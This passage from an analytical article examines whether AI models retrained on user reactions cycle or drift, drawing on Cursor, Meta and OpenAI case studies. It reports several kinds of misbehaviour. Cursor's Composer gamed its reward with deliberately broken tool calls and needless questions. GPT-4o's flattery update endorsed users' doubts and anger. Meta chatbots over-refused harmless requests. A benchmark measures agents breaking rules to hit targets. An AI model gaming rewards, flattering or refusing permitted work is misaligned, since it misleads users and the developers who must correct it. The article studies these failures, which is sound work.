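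Corrêa and colleagues tested such a loop on planning puzzles. They gave a small language model, Qwen3 4B, 1,000 puzzles in each of three domains: stacking blocks, directing Mars rovers, and pushing boxes in the game Sokoban. A program standing in for users discarded every plan that did not work. For each puzzle, the researchers kept the shortest valid plan that any version had found, and trained the next version on those plans. After five rounds, the average number of solved puzzles had risen by 196 percent for both blocks and Sokoban, and by 401 percent for rovers. Later versions also found longer plans, so the improvement did not come only from avoiding careless mistakes.

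The scores fluctuated slightly in the later rounds, which Corrêa and colleagues attribute to chance in how the model generates answers. Five rounds are too few to rule out a slow cycle, but nothing in the set-up would cause one, because the program's standard for a valid plan never changed.

They also proved that this selection acts as an unstated reward. In REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, each answer shifts the model's weights to make that answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. If the reward is 1 for a kept answer and 0 for a discarded one, only the kept answers shift the weights, and they do so in the same direction as ordinary training on those answers. The result also holds for plans from earlier versions once the method reweights them.

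The developer may therefore be rewarding behaviour that nobody chose. For example, if people mostly post answers that the current model should have refused to give, training on those posts could undo some of the model's safety training. Real users also make mistakes that the planning program did not. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) proves that a simple statistical model retrained with a verifier converges to the verifier's beliefs, and that a strongly biased verifier makes the model worse.

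A retraining loop can also settle on a poor outcome when users and developers want the same thing. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) models users who adapt to an AI system through prompts that only partly reveal what they want. The developer retrains the system "greedily", choosing what looks best on the data so far without trying alternatives to learn about them. In every version of the problem, the loop has some chance of stopping at a suboptimal outcome. For example, a better way of answering might happen to do badly in its first few trials. The system would then drop it, so no new data could correct the mistake.

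In some versions of the problem, the retraining loop ends strictly worse than it began, and a developer who saw the system stop changing could mistake that stability for success. Banihashem and colleagues study a stylised model, so their result shows that such losses are possible but not how often they happen in real products.

### What could reverse the sign

Two models that learn from each other can alternate between opposite errors for a while. Suppose each trains on human text and the other's output, but not its own. If one overuses a word by as much as the other underuses it, each retraining reverses their roles. When 90% of the training text comes from the other model (s = 0.9), the difference between them shrinks by a tenth each time, and without human text the reversals would never end. But if each model trained equally on both models' output, the two errors would cancel after one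 round. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others’ outputs?* (2025) reports experiments showing that models can pick up new concepts from each other but also become more alike.

Selection may also work differently with several models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which interaction between models strengthens, weakens or reverses the effect of human curation. A reversal here means that curation makes a model fit people's preferences less well, not that the model swings from one version to the next.

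The amount of generated text could also limit itself. If generated text makes models worse, people may use them less and write more themselves, which would improve the next training set. In the economic model of *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), AI first displaces workers, then part of that displacement reverses as data quality falls, and the pattern does not repeat.

Readers might also come to dislike a model's style. Once they recognise "delve" as a mark of AI text, writers have a reason to delete it. In the earlier example, if writers deleted it from all AI drafts, published text would contain it once per million words instead of 10 times, and the next model would learn to underuse it. If writers then stopped worrying about the word, copying would bring it back, but only to the human level of 10. For the word to become overused again, something else would have to push it above that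 level, such as raters who prefer answers that contain it.

### Did writers drop the words that gave AI away?

Some of these words rose and then fell. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. But "underscore", another word that researchers had linked to AI, kept rising, from 0.12 in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026.

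Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, checked whether this pattern is unusual. They looked at the words whose use in computer science abstracts had changed most within each three-year window since 2014. Far more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any earlier window. They also proved, in a model where the AI is never retrained, that a trait which detectors penalise never falls when people gain access to AI and never rises when detection begins. Because the model leaves out retraining, the proof does not show whether the trait would come back.

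The cause of the fall matters because only some explanations involve writers deliberately avoiding the words. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and similar words began to decline in abstracts in April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked them to ChatGPT. Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, but OpenAI didn't release that model until May. Geng and Trotta argue that a new model would have affected abstracts later, so authors were probably avoiding the words. This is good evidence about the start of the decline, but weaker evidence about the following two years.

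Kosch and colleagues think newer models simply use these words less, since authors who wanted to hide their use of AI would have dropped "underscore" too. The growing use of em dashes, which are at least as notorious as "delve", also counts against the idea that authors are generally avoiding known signs of AI. According to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), the share of medical preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after language models became widely available, and reached almost one in four in the third quarter of 2025.

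Editing by hand may also have a weak effect. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their own style. They removed words such as "exploring" and "guiding" only twice each, out of some 15 to 30 chances per word. They were not trying to hide their use of AI, though, and authors worried about their reputation might edit more thoroughly.

Use of "delve" has returned to roughly its old level, but none of these studies found a second rise, so they do not yet show a cycle. They also did not test whether writers' edits changed what later models learned. Researchers could test whether writers are removing the word or models are producing it less by giving archived and current models the same writing tasks. If the current models still produced "delve" as often as the old ones, writers would have to be removing it. If they produced it less, researchers would still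 need to find out whether the cause was the edited text in the training data or a deliberate change by the developer.

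## Three products retrained on their users' reactions

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much writers' edits to words like "delve" affected later training sets, but the makers of three products have described how their users' reactions feed into training. Cursor retrains a coding model on what programmers do with its edits. Meta retrained its social chatbots on conversations with users, and OpenAI has trained ChatGPT partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each product, some habit of the model grew too strong and the developers then reduced it. This pattern would have to repeat to count as a cycle.

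### A coding model with a new version every five hours

Cursor makes a program for writing software, and Composer is its language model for editing code on a user's instructions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training loop that starts with billions of tokens (pieces of words and code) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The loop takes about five hours, so Cursor could produce about 33 versions in a week.

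Speed matters because users' reactions then concern the version Cursor is adjusting, or nearly the same one. Jackson and colleagues expect older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it stops raising the reward. Cursor's loop is closest to the one in the earlier sections that takes a single training step per deployment. In Hardt's linear analysis, such a loop is less prone to overshooting than one that refits fully each time.

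Cursor also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users. With the retrained Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the wait for an answer fell by 10.3 percent. This is evidence that the retrained model served users better, but it doesn't show whether the many versions in between improved steadily or went back and forth.

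### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not result in a negative reward.

To see why, suppose that a solved task earns 1 and a failed one −1 (the numbers are invented). On a task that Composer would solve one time in five, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, so a broken call, which earns 0, is better. The same holds for any task that Composer would fail more often than not. In the planning puzzles of Corrêa and colleagues, discarding an answer also amounted to a reward of zero, but no answer could earn less than that. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then earns −1, so a real attempt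 is never worse.

The other failure was subtler because asking the user a question is often desirable, as when a request is unclear. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. It therefore learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. The reward kept favouring fewer edits, however few Composer was already making.

A reward can have a point at which this pressure stops. Cursor's Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next change, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. In the simplified reward given by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, a suggestion earns on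 average

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so it pays to suggest nothing only when p is below 25 percent. The retrained Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about 1 percent more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab became quieter without becoming less useful.

Jackson and colleagues attribute Composer's lack of a stopping point to a quirk in the reward, but they do not specify the quirk. A rule that scores each edit against the average edit and gives every question zero would have this effect. Suppose Composer faces five equally common tasks, on which its edits have a 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent chance of surviving in the code. The average is 70 percent, so the two weakest edits score below zero and Composer switches to questions on those tasks. The average for the remaining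 edits is then 80 percent, which puts the edit with a 70 percent chance below zero too.

| Round | Tasks on which Composer edits | Share of edits that survive | Surviving edits per five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 70% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 85% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |

The share of edits that survive rises throughout, even though Composer is becoming less useful. One of the gains in Cursor's A/B test was a rise in this kind of measure. Dissatisfied messages also fell, which makes it less likely that needless questions produced that gain, because users would probably have complained about them.

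Cursor discovered the needless questions because it also tracked how often Composer edited at all. Its engineers saw the rate falling and changed the reward to stabilise it. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder than a simulated test does, since a reward that captured what users want could only lead to a better model. In both failures, the reward did not capture what users wanted.

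Both failures pushed the model in one direction, so neither was a cycle. In the invented example, retraining ends at a model that hardly edits, which further retraining would leave unchanged. Only the engineers reversed the movement. To produce a cycle, they would have to overcorrect so that Composer edited too eagerly, then overcorrect in the other direction, and so on, but Jackson and colleagues report only one fall and one correction.

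Keeping the loop steady may become harder as tasks get longer. Most feedback on Composer's suggested edits now arrives within an hour, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for several hours before the user looks at the result. If Cursor kept releasing a new version every five hours, some feedback would concern a model it had already replaced. In the traffic models, drivers swung between roads because they were reacting to outdated information.

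### Fifteen versions of Meta's chatbots

Meta has published a fuller record in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built V1 to V7 before the public launch on 29 July 2024, relying mainly on internal testing. It released V8 to V15 between August 2024 and April 2025.

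For each version, contractors and Meta staff chatted with the latest model and gave feedback. After the launch, Meta added a sample of users' conversations. It filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and limited each character to 3 percent of the sample. Annotators then compared pairs of replies, flagged needless refusals and rewrote poor replies. Meta used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how engaging people will find a reply.

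The next chatbot started again from Meta's general model, Llama 3.1. It first learned to imitate high-scoring replies to recent messages, with safety data and some of Llama's original training examples mixed in. After a small round of urgent fixes to safety and style, reinforcement learning pushed its replies towards higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model trained on all comparisons collected so far, while the chatbot trained mainly on recent conversations. When Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on conversations with either the latest version of the chatbot or earlier versions, the recent data gave 1.6 percent more engagement breadth and 10.6 percent more depth than the older data. Breadth measures how regularly people use the chatbots, and depth measures how much they use them if they use them at all.

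Before the launch, human raters preferred V3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4 percent of comparisons, and preferred V7 to GPT-4o in 46.2 percent. After the launch, Meta ran a seven-day test of each new version against the one in use.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | up | up | first new version after the launch |
| V9 | up | up | images on request, which added 1.7% to breadth |
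| V10 | up | up | images without a request, helping to add 2.1% to breadth |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | emoji use jumped |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | emoji use stayed high |
| V13 | up | up | Meta began to reduce emoji use |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | |
| V15 | up | up | |

Nie and colleagues attribute V12's failure to overfitting to the reward model. On users' conversations, the reward model scored V12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. On internal conversations, V12's win rate was only 43.7 percent. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly but unreliably. Meta has since tried to keep the win rate on users' conversations below 65 percent, and ideally around 60.

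That rule works like a limit on the size of each update, which stabilized several of the simpler loops. But it limits only changes that the reward model can detect, so a version could change its style a great deal and still win just 60 percent of comparisons.

### Emojis and refusals that came and went

Emoji use is the closest thing to a swing in Meta's record. After V12, the developers changed the annotators' guidelines and the mix of training data, and emojis became less frequent. Nie and colleagues link V12's heavy emoji use to its loss of engagement, but V11 also used many emojis and was one of the most successful versions, so emojis may not have been what users disliked.

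An experiment shows how emoji use could reinforce itself. The researchers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so the scores could not favour emojis. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated the earlier turns in its training conversations. If those turns came from a version that used many emojis, the next version would use more. This feedback is self-fulfilling, so the reversal had to come from elsewhere, in this case from the developers.

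Other traits also got worse before they improved. On internal conversations, the share of harmless requests the chatbot refused rose above 30 percent in V5 and V6 and ended near 20 percent in V15. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in V2 to 17.9 percent in V4, rose to 22.2 percent in V5, then fell to 5.8 percent by V8. Nie and colleagues call the process "self-correcting" and "fundamentally stable and convergent".

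"Self-correcting" is a fair description if the people who made the corrections count as part of the loop. "Convergent" is harder to defend, because a loop that approaches a stable model should change less and less from one version to the next, and V14, the second-to-last version, had the largest gain in breadth. Meta also kept changing the loop by adding images, switching reinforcement learning methods and introducing the limit on win rates.

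The record does not fit a cycle either. Each of these traits has one main peak, and none is known to have returned to its old level and risen again. Emoji use in V15 was still more than three times as high as in V1. Only three versions came after V12, too few for a slow cycle to show.

The reward models provide a further check on whether annotators' tastes reversed. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 was right about 56 to 58 percent of the time on later batches of ready-made conversations, and 50 to 51 percent on later batches in which annotators chatted with the model themselves. It predicted preferences in the newer conversations poorly, but if tastes had reversed, its accuracy should have fallen below 50 percent. Later reward models, trained on all the data, also remained accurate on the oldest batch. These averages could still mask a reversal in one trait, such as a growing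 dislike of emojis.

The A/B tests do not rule out a cycle. If users tire of any style after a few weeks, each new version could win its seven-day test by being different, even if the styles eventually repeated. Total engagement rose over the nine months after the launch, but Nie and colleagues say the new models were not the only reason.

### A flattering update, released and withdrawn

Meta decided against using thumbs-up ratings directly as a reward. Users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, where friendly closing remarks are common, so a model trained to earn them would learn to flatter. It would also learn to give long answers instead of asking clarifying questions, because users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a question. That would be the opposite of Composer's error, since the direction a model drifts depends on what its reward leaves out.

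Nie and colleagues compare the flattery problem to what happened at OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI had already released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the next update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse.

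OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for release measured flattery specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released the model.

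The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The model now endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since added tests for flattery, and it promised to block releases over such problems even when A/B test results look good.

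OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to the previous version of GPT-4o by restoring an archived copy rather than by retraining. The sequence would have become a cycle if training on users' reactions to the restored version had produced the flattering one again. OpenAI changed its procedures to prevent that.

The episode did include a delay that could drive repeated swings. Users rewarded agreeable answers immediately, but the objections came days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A company that follows the immediate feedback until it can no longer ignore the later objections, and then does the reverse, can overshoot in both directions.

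### Warmth after the rollback

ChatGPT next had the opposite problem, as some users found its new model, GPT-5, cold. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately, partly from people who had grown attached to an older model's personality. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes OpenAI promising subtle changes after feedback that the model was too formal, and reports that these changes had already drawn new complaints.

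The updated GPT-5 used phrases such as "good question" more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* also reports that OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. If so, ChatGPT moved back towards GPT-4o's warmth but not its agreeableness, and a chart of warmth alone would have exaggerated how far it had returned to GPT-4o's behaviour. In November, GPT-5.1 had an even more conversational tone and new preset personalities, including "Friendly", "Professional" and "Quirky", according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025).

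OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe further changes in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | more conversational |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | more measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | fewer caveats, dead ends and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
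| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | more natural in everyday conversation, fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
| 24 June | GPT-5.5 Instant | adapts better when users push back on an answer |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | more reliable facts, more focused answers |

Only the January and February changes, which came 19 days apart, look like a move in one direction followed by a move back. Most of the others concern different habits. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* that OpenAI advertised the June update as making the model "more fun to talk to". That update could have made the model more or less agreeable, since a model that adapts when a user objects may be correcting a mistake or giving in.

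The notes show one clearer reversal before the April 2025 update. On 29 January 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would use more emojis. On 27 March, it wrote that early testers were seeing slightly fewer.

Reversals alone are weak evidence of a cycle. If OpenAI had tossed a coin to decide whether to make each version warmer or cooler, about half of the updates would have reversed the previous one. A cycle would also need a regular order and spacing, and the swings in ChatGPT's warmth have neither. The April update lasted three days, while the move towards warmth that began in August 2025 continued into January.

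### When a correction goes too far

The clearest case of overshooting concerns how often ChatGPT used people's names. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, reports that in September 2026 some users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every answer with their name. OpenAI told the model to use names less. After GPT-6.2 arrived in late November, people complained that it never used their names, and one user counted six conversations without a mention. In December, OpenAI's Justin Bleuel admitted that the company had "overcorrected" and announced a fix.

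In this case, the developers' response to complaints closes the loop, whether they change the training data, the reward or only an instruction. A simple formula describes it. Let x_t be the share of answers in which version t uses the person's name, x* the share that the developers want, and k the size of their correction relative to the gap. The next version then has

$$x_{t+1}-x^*=(1-k)\,(x_t-x^*)+u_t$$

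where u_t is any change that the developers did not intend. Apart from u_t, this is the traffic app's loop with 1 − k in place of b. A correction with k = 1 is exactly right, and one between 1 and 2 overshoots by less each time.

Suppose ChatGPT used names in 80 percent of answers in September and 5 percent in November. If OpenAI wanted 20 percent, k was 1.25, and another equally strong correction would bring the rate to about 24 percent, almost ending the swings. If it wanted 40 percent, k was nearly 1.9, and an equally strong correction would bring the rate back up to 71 percent. The September and November figures fit both cases, so an observer would need to know OpenAI's target or see the next version to distinguish them. OpenAI has published neither its target nor any measurement of how often ChatGPT uses names.

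The unintended changes may matter more than k. Bleuel wrote that OpenAI had given the instruction to the previous model. One possible explanation is that OpenAI left it in place and GPT-6.2 followed it more strictly, so a correction that suited one model was excessive for the next. ChatGPT told some users that it had instructions to avoid their names, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is not reliable.

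From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main chat model at least seven times in under 16 months. Each replacement can shift many habits at once, so a swing that was dying out can start again from a new place. Similarly, in the side-blotched lizards, the weather kept restarting a cycle that would otherwise have faded. OpenAI's priority also changed, from reducing flattery after April 2025 to making the model sound less formal after GPT-5's launch. When x* changes, a model's warmth can go up and down even if every correction is exactly right.

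Users' tastes also differ, so complaints can continue in both directions even if no one overcorrects. People who like the current version have little reason to write about it until the company takes it away. In November, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of that model called GPT-6.2 inferior, much as fans of GPT-4o had objected to GPT-5. If developers respond mainly to complaints, they will be under pressure to make a warm model cooler and a cool model warmer.

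OpenAI acknowledged after the rollback that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Its preset personalities, and the settings for warmth and emoji use that it offered by January 2026, address this problem. Like Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures, they keep several behaviours available at once, but users choose among them instead of being assigned one at random. A change to the default therefore matters less to users who have picked another tone.

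OpenAI describes ChatGPT's tone in words rather than numbers, so it is unclear whether the chatbot's personality is cycling, settling or drifting. The company does publish numbers for other qualities. *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that, on a set of financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68 percent less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. A flattery score for every version on one fixed set of questions would show whether flattery keeps returning to old levels.

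Users' impressions cannot replace such a score. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some people find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, but the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise. Outsiders have limited time to compare versions themselves, because OpenAI generally keeps a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after releasing its successor. It removed GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 between February and June 2026.

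## What tests of single versions can miss

A company or auditor that wants to know whether a fault keeps returning has to decide which versions to test, and a poor choice can hide a cycle completely. Suppose an invented assistant gives dangerous answers to some share of a fixed set of risky questions, and in version t that share is

$$\text{failure rate}_t = 2\% + 1.5\%\times\cos\frac{2\pi t}{6}$$

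The rate is 3.5 percent in version 0, falls to 0.5 percent in version 3, and returns to 3.5 percent in version 6. The table shows what testers would find on different schedules if every test measured the rate exactly.

| Versions tested | Failure rates found, in percent | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 12, 18 … | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 … | constant and poor |
| 3, 9, 15, 21 … | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 … | constant and good |
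| 0, 5, 10, 15 … | 3.5, 2.75, 1.25, 0.5 … | steady improvement |
| 0, 4, 8, 12 … | 3.5, 1.25, 1.25, 3.5 … | averages 2, but 0.5 never appears |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 … | 0.5, 2.75, 2.75, 0.5 … | averages 2, but 3.5 never appears |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 … | 3.5, 2.75, 1.25, 0.5, 1.25, 2.75, 3.5 … | a cycle of six versions |

The third schedule is perhaps the most misleading. The rate appears to fall for 15 versions and then rise for another 15, so a six-version cycle looks like a 30-version cycle, an effect engineers call aliasing.

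The standard rule for evenly spaced tests is to test more than twice per cycle, which here means at least every second version. That is enough to find the length of the cycle but not its worst point. Testing versions 1, 3, 5 and so on gives a repeating sequence of 2.75, 0.5 and 2.75, which misses the worst value, 3.5.

Testing at irregular intervals helps. Astronomers' observations are often unevenly spaced, and *Irregular time series in astronomy and the use of the Lomb-Scargle periodogram* (2013) notes that this drastically reduces aliasing. In an example from *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017), observations that averaged one a week were enough to identify a period of 2.58 hours. An auditor could likewise test each version of the assistant with a probability of one in six. Every phase would eventually be tested, but it would take 17 tests, or about 100 versions, for a 95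 percent chance of testing the worst phase at least once.

Real version histories are mostly too short to show a cycle, but they show what infrequent testing can miss. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested three successive versions from each of seven families of language models on writing secure code. Among other things, they measured the share of tasks on which a model wrote a working program but no secure one in 50 attempts. For the main Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models, this share rose in the middle version and fell in the newest. Anyone who compared only the first and newest versions would have missed the rise.

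One version's test result is also a poor guide to the next version's. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI agents broke rules to reach a performance target. From one generation to the next, the rate rose in four model families and fell in five. Some of these changes may be due to chance. With 80 independent runs per model and a true rate of 30 percent, the measured rates of two identical models could easily differ by up to 14 percentage points.

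### Limits on the average and limits on every version

The invented assistant meets a 2.5 percent limit on the average over a full cycle, but it would fail the same limit applied to every version, because three in every six versions break it.

An average is a reasonable measure when failures are small, people can correct them, and only the total matters. Even then, each version should be weighted by how many people use it. If the worst version stays in use three times as long as each of the others, the average rises from 2 to about 2.4 percent. When a failure can do permanent harm, a limit that every version must meet makes more sense, because the lower risk in version 3 doesn't help someone harmed by version 0.

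Some guarantees, including the one for stable mixtures, cover only the average. In populations whose quiet periods keep getting longer, that average may never settle, so whether it meets a limit can depend on when the averaging stops.

Checking every version against a limit on failures requires larger tests. With 100 questions, the worst version of the assistant has a 3 percent chance of passing without a single failure, and the best has a 39 percent chance of failing at least once. With 1,000 questions, the two are easy to tell apart, because the worst is expected to fail 35 times and the best 5 times.

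Averaging over different kinds of failure causes a similar problem, because an overall improvement can hide a weakness that appears or returns. OpenAI's main models improved more consistently than most in the tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues. The share of their programs that worked but were insecure fell from 30 to 13 percent. But OpenAI's newest models sometimes wrote code that read beyond the end of a block of memory, which GPT-4o had never done. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that runs a user's text as a program, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started doing it again. Several of these weaknesses appear in only one or two of the benchmark's tasks, so the results may not hold for other code.

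A better overall score can also hide new errors on questions the model used to answer correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these "negative flips". They studied five updates of small open models. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 problems that the old version had solved. They looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large shift in the probabilities the model assigns to words. No single sign worked best across all tasks and updates, so a tester cannot rely on one to choose which old questions to retest.

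### Telling a cycle from noise and drift

Hardt's ratio of successive changes, which gave the traffic app's feedback coefficient, needs only three versions. Suppose three versions of a model predict that 0.30, 0.58 and 0.356 of a platform's visitors will click on a link. The changes are +0.28 and −0.224, so the second is −0.8 times the first. If this pattern continues, the next versions are 0.535, 0.392 and 0.507, and the swings shrink towards

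$$\frac{0.58+0.8\times 0.30}{1+0.8}\approx 0.456$$

The ratio describes the loop as the company currently runs it. Hardt shows that if training includes a penalty d, the feedback coefficient b is the ratio times 1 + d. With a ratio of −0.8 and d = 0.5, b would be −1.2, so the swings would start to grow if the company dropped the penalty.

Outside changes distort the ratio, as terms and holidays did for the traffic app. If a holiday lowered clicks by 0.1 while the company was collecting data for the third version, that version would be 0.256 and the ratio would be −1.16, so a loop that is settling would look as if its swings were growing. If an outside change raised clicks by 0.1 instead, the ratio would be −0.44, and the swings would seem to be dying out much faster than they are.

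For a model that makes many predictions, Hardt pools the changes into one ratio, which can hide opposite effects. Suppose half of the predictions have a ratio of −1.1, the other half have a ratio of +0.5, and their first changes are equally large. The pooled ratio is then −0.3, so the loop appears to settle quickly even though half of the predictions are swinging more and more widely.

Noise alone can also produce a negative ratio. When versions vary at random around a fixed value, the version after an unusually high one is usually lower. Over a long record without any feedback, the pooled ratio is about −0.5.

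Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, calculated how much scatter to expect. In the simplest case, the average outcome is m + bθ when the company deploys the prediction θ, and individual outcomes vary around it with standard deviation σ. Each version is the mean of N new outcomes, and the first version predicts 0. After T retrainings, the expected squared distance from the stable model is

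$$\mathbb{E}(\theta_T-\theta_{PS})^2=\frac{m^2\,b^{2T}}{(1-b)^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1-b^{2T}}{1-b^2}$$

The first term is the starting error, which fades if b is between −1 and 1. The second term grows towards σ²/(N(1 − b²)). For the click model without a penalty, b is −0.8 and σ is about 0.5. With 100 visitors per version, the typical distance of the versions from 0.456 settles at 0.083. The versions would keep jumping between values such as 0.37 and 0.54, mostly from one side of 0.456 to the other, even though the same loop would settle with unlimited data.

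A company can collect more data to check whether scatter explains the movement. With 10,000 visitors per version, the typical distance falls to 0.008, while a true cycle would keep its size. Kabra and Patel prove that the scatter disappears if the samples keep growing, however slowly, or if a growing penalty keeps each version close to the last.

Sampling errors build up because an error in one version changes the data for the next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary confidence intervals leave out the error inherited from earlier versions, so they are too narrow. In the click example, an ordinary 95 percent interval would contain the stable value only about 76 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues found the same problem in simulations and in a test with a program that assigns questions to language models and learns from the answers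 it receives. Their corrected intervals depend on how strongly the data react to the model, which they estimate by making small deliberate changes to the model they deploy.

With a longer record, a tester can calculate the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each version's value matches the value a given number of versions earlier. For a lasting six-version cycle, the autocorrelation is high at distances of 6, 12 and 18 versions. For the noisy click model, it is −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51 at distances of one, two and three versions, and about 0.1 at a distance of ten. Under slow drift, neighbouring versions are similar and the autocorrelation falls gradually with distance.

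According to *Time-Series Analysis*, 95 percent of the autocorrelations in a series of n purely random values lie within about ±1.96/√n. Distinguishing an autocorrelation of 0.5 from chance therefore takes at least 16 versions, and distinguishing one of 0.2 takes about 96. For Meta's 15 chatbot versions, the range is ±0.51, so only a strong cycle would be detectable. With the 33 versions that Cursor could release in a week, the range would narrow to ±0.34.

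Checking many possible cycle lengths produces false alarms. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) had one fixed version of GPT-4o answer the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no drift, but attributed about 20 percent of the variation to daily and weekly rhythms, possibly because the provider saves computing power when demand is high. They shuffled the results 1,000 times and counted a rhythm as significant if it was stronger than in 95 percent of the shuffled series. But they checked about 88 frequencies, so around four would have passed by chance. Only six passed, so the evidence for these rhythms is weak. Testers can still easily guard against such rhythms by testing old and new versions at the same hours.

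Comparing a new version with archived ones can show whether the model has returned to an earlier state. Equal scores alone can't show this. If versions 0 and 6 of the assistant each fail 35 of 1,000 questions for unrelated reasons, they will have about one failed question in common. If version 6 is a true return to version 0, most of the failed questions will be the same. Some questions are hard for every version, so a tester should also check how much the failures of other pairs of versions overlap.

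| Method | Versions needed | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of successive changes | 3 | outside changes and noise |
| Comparison with expected scatter | about 20 to measure the scatter to within a third, more with strong feedback | a wrong value for b |
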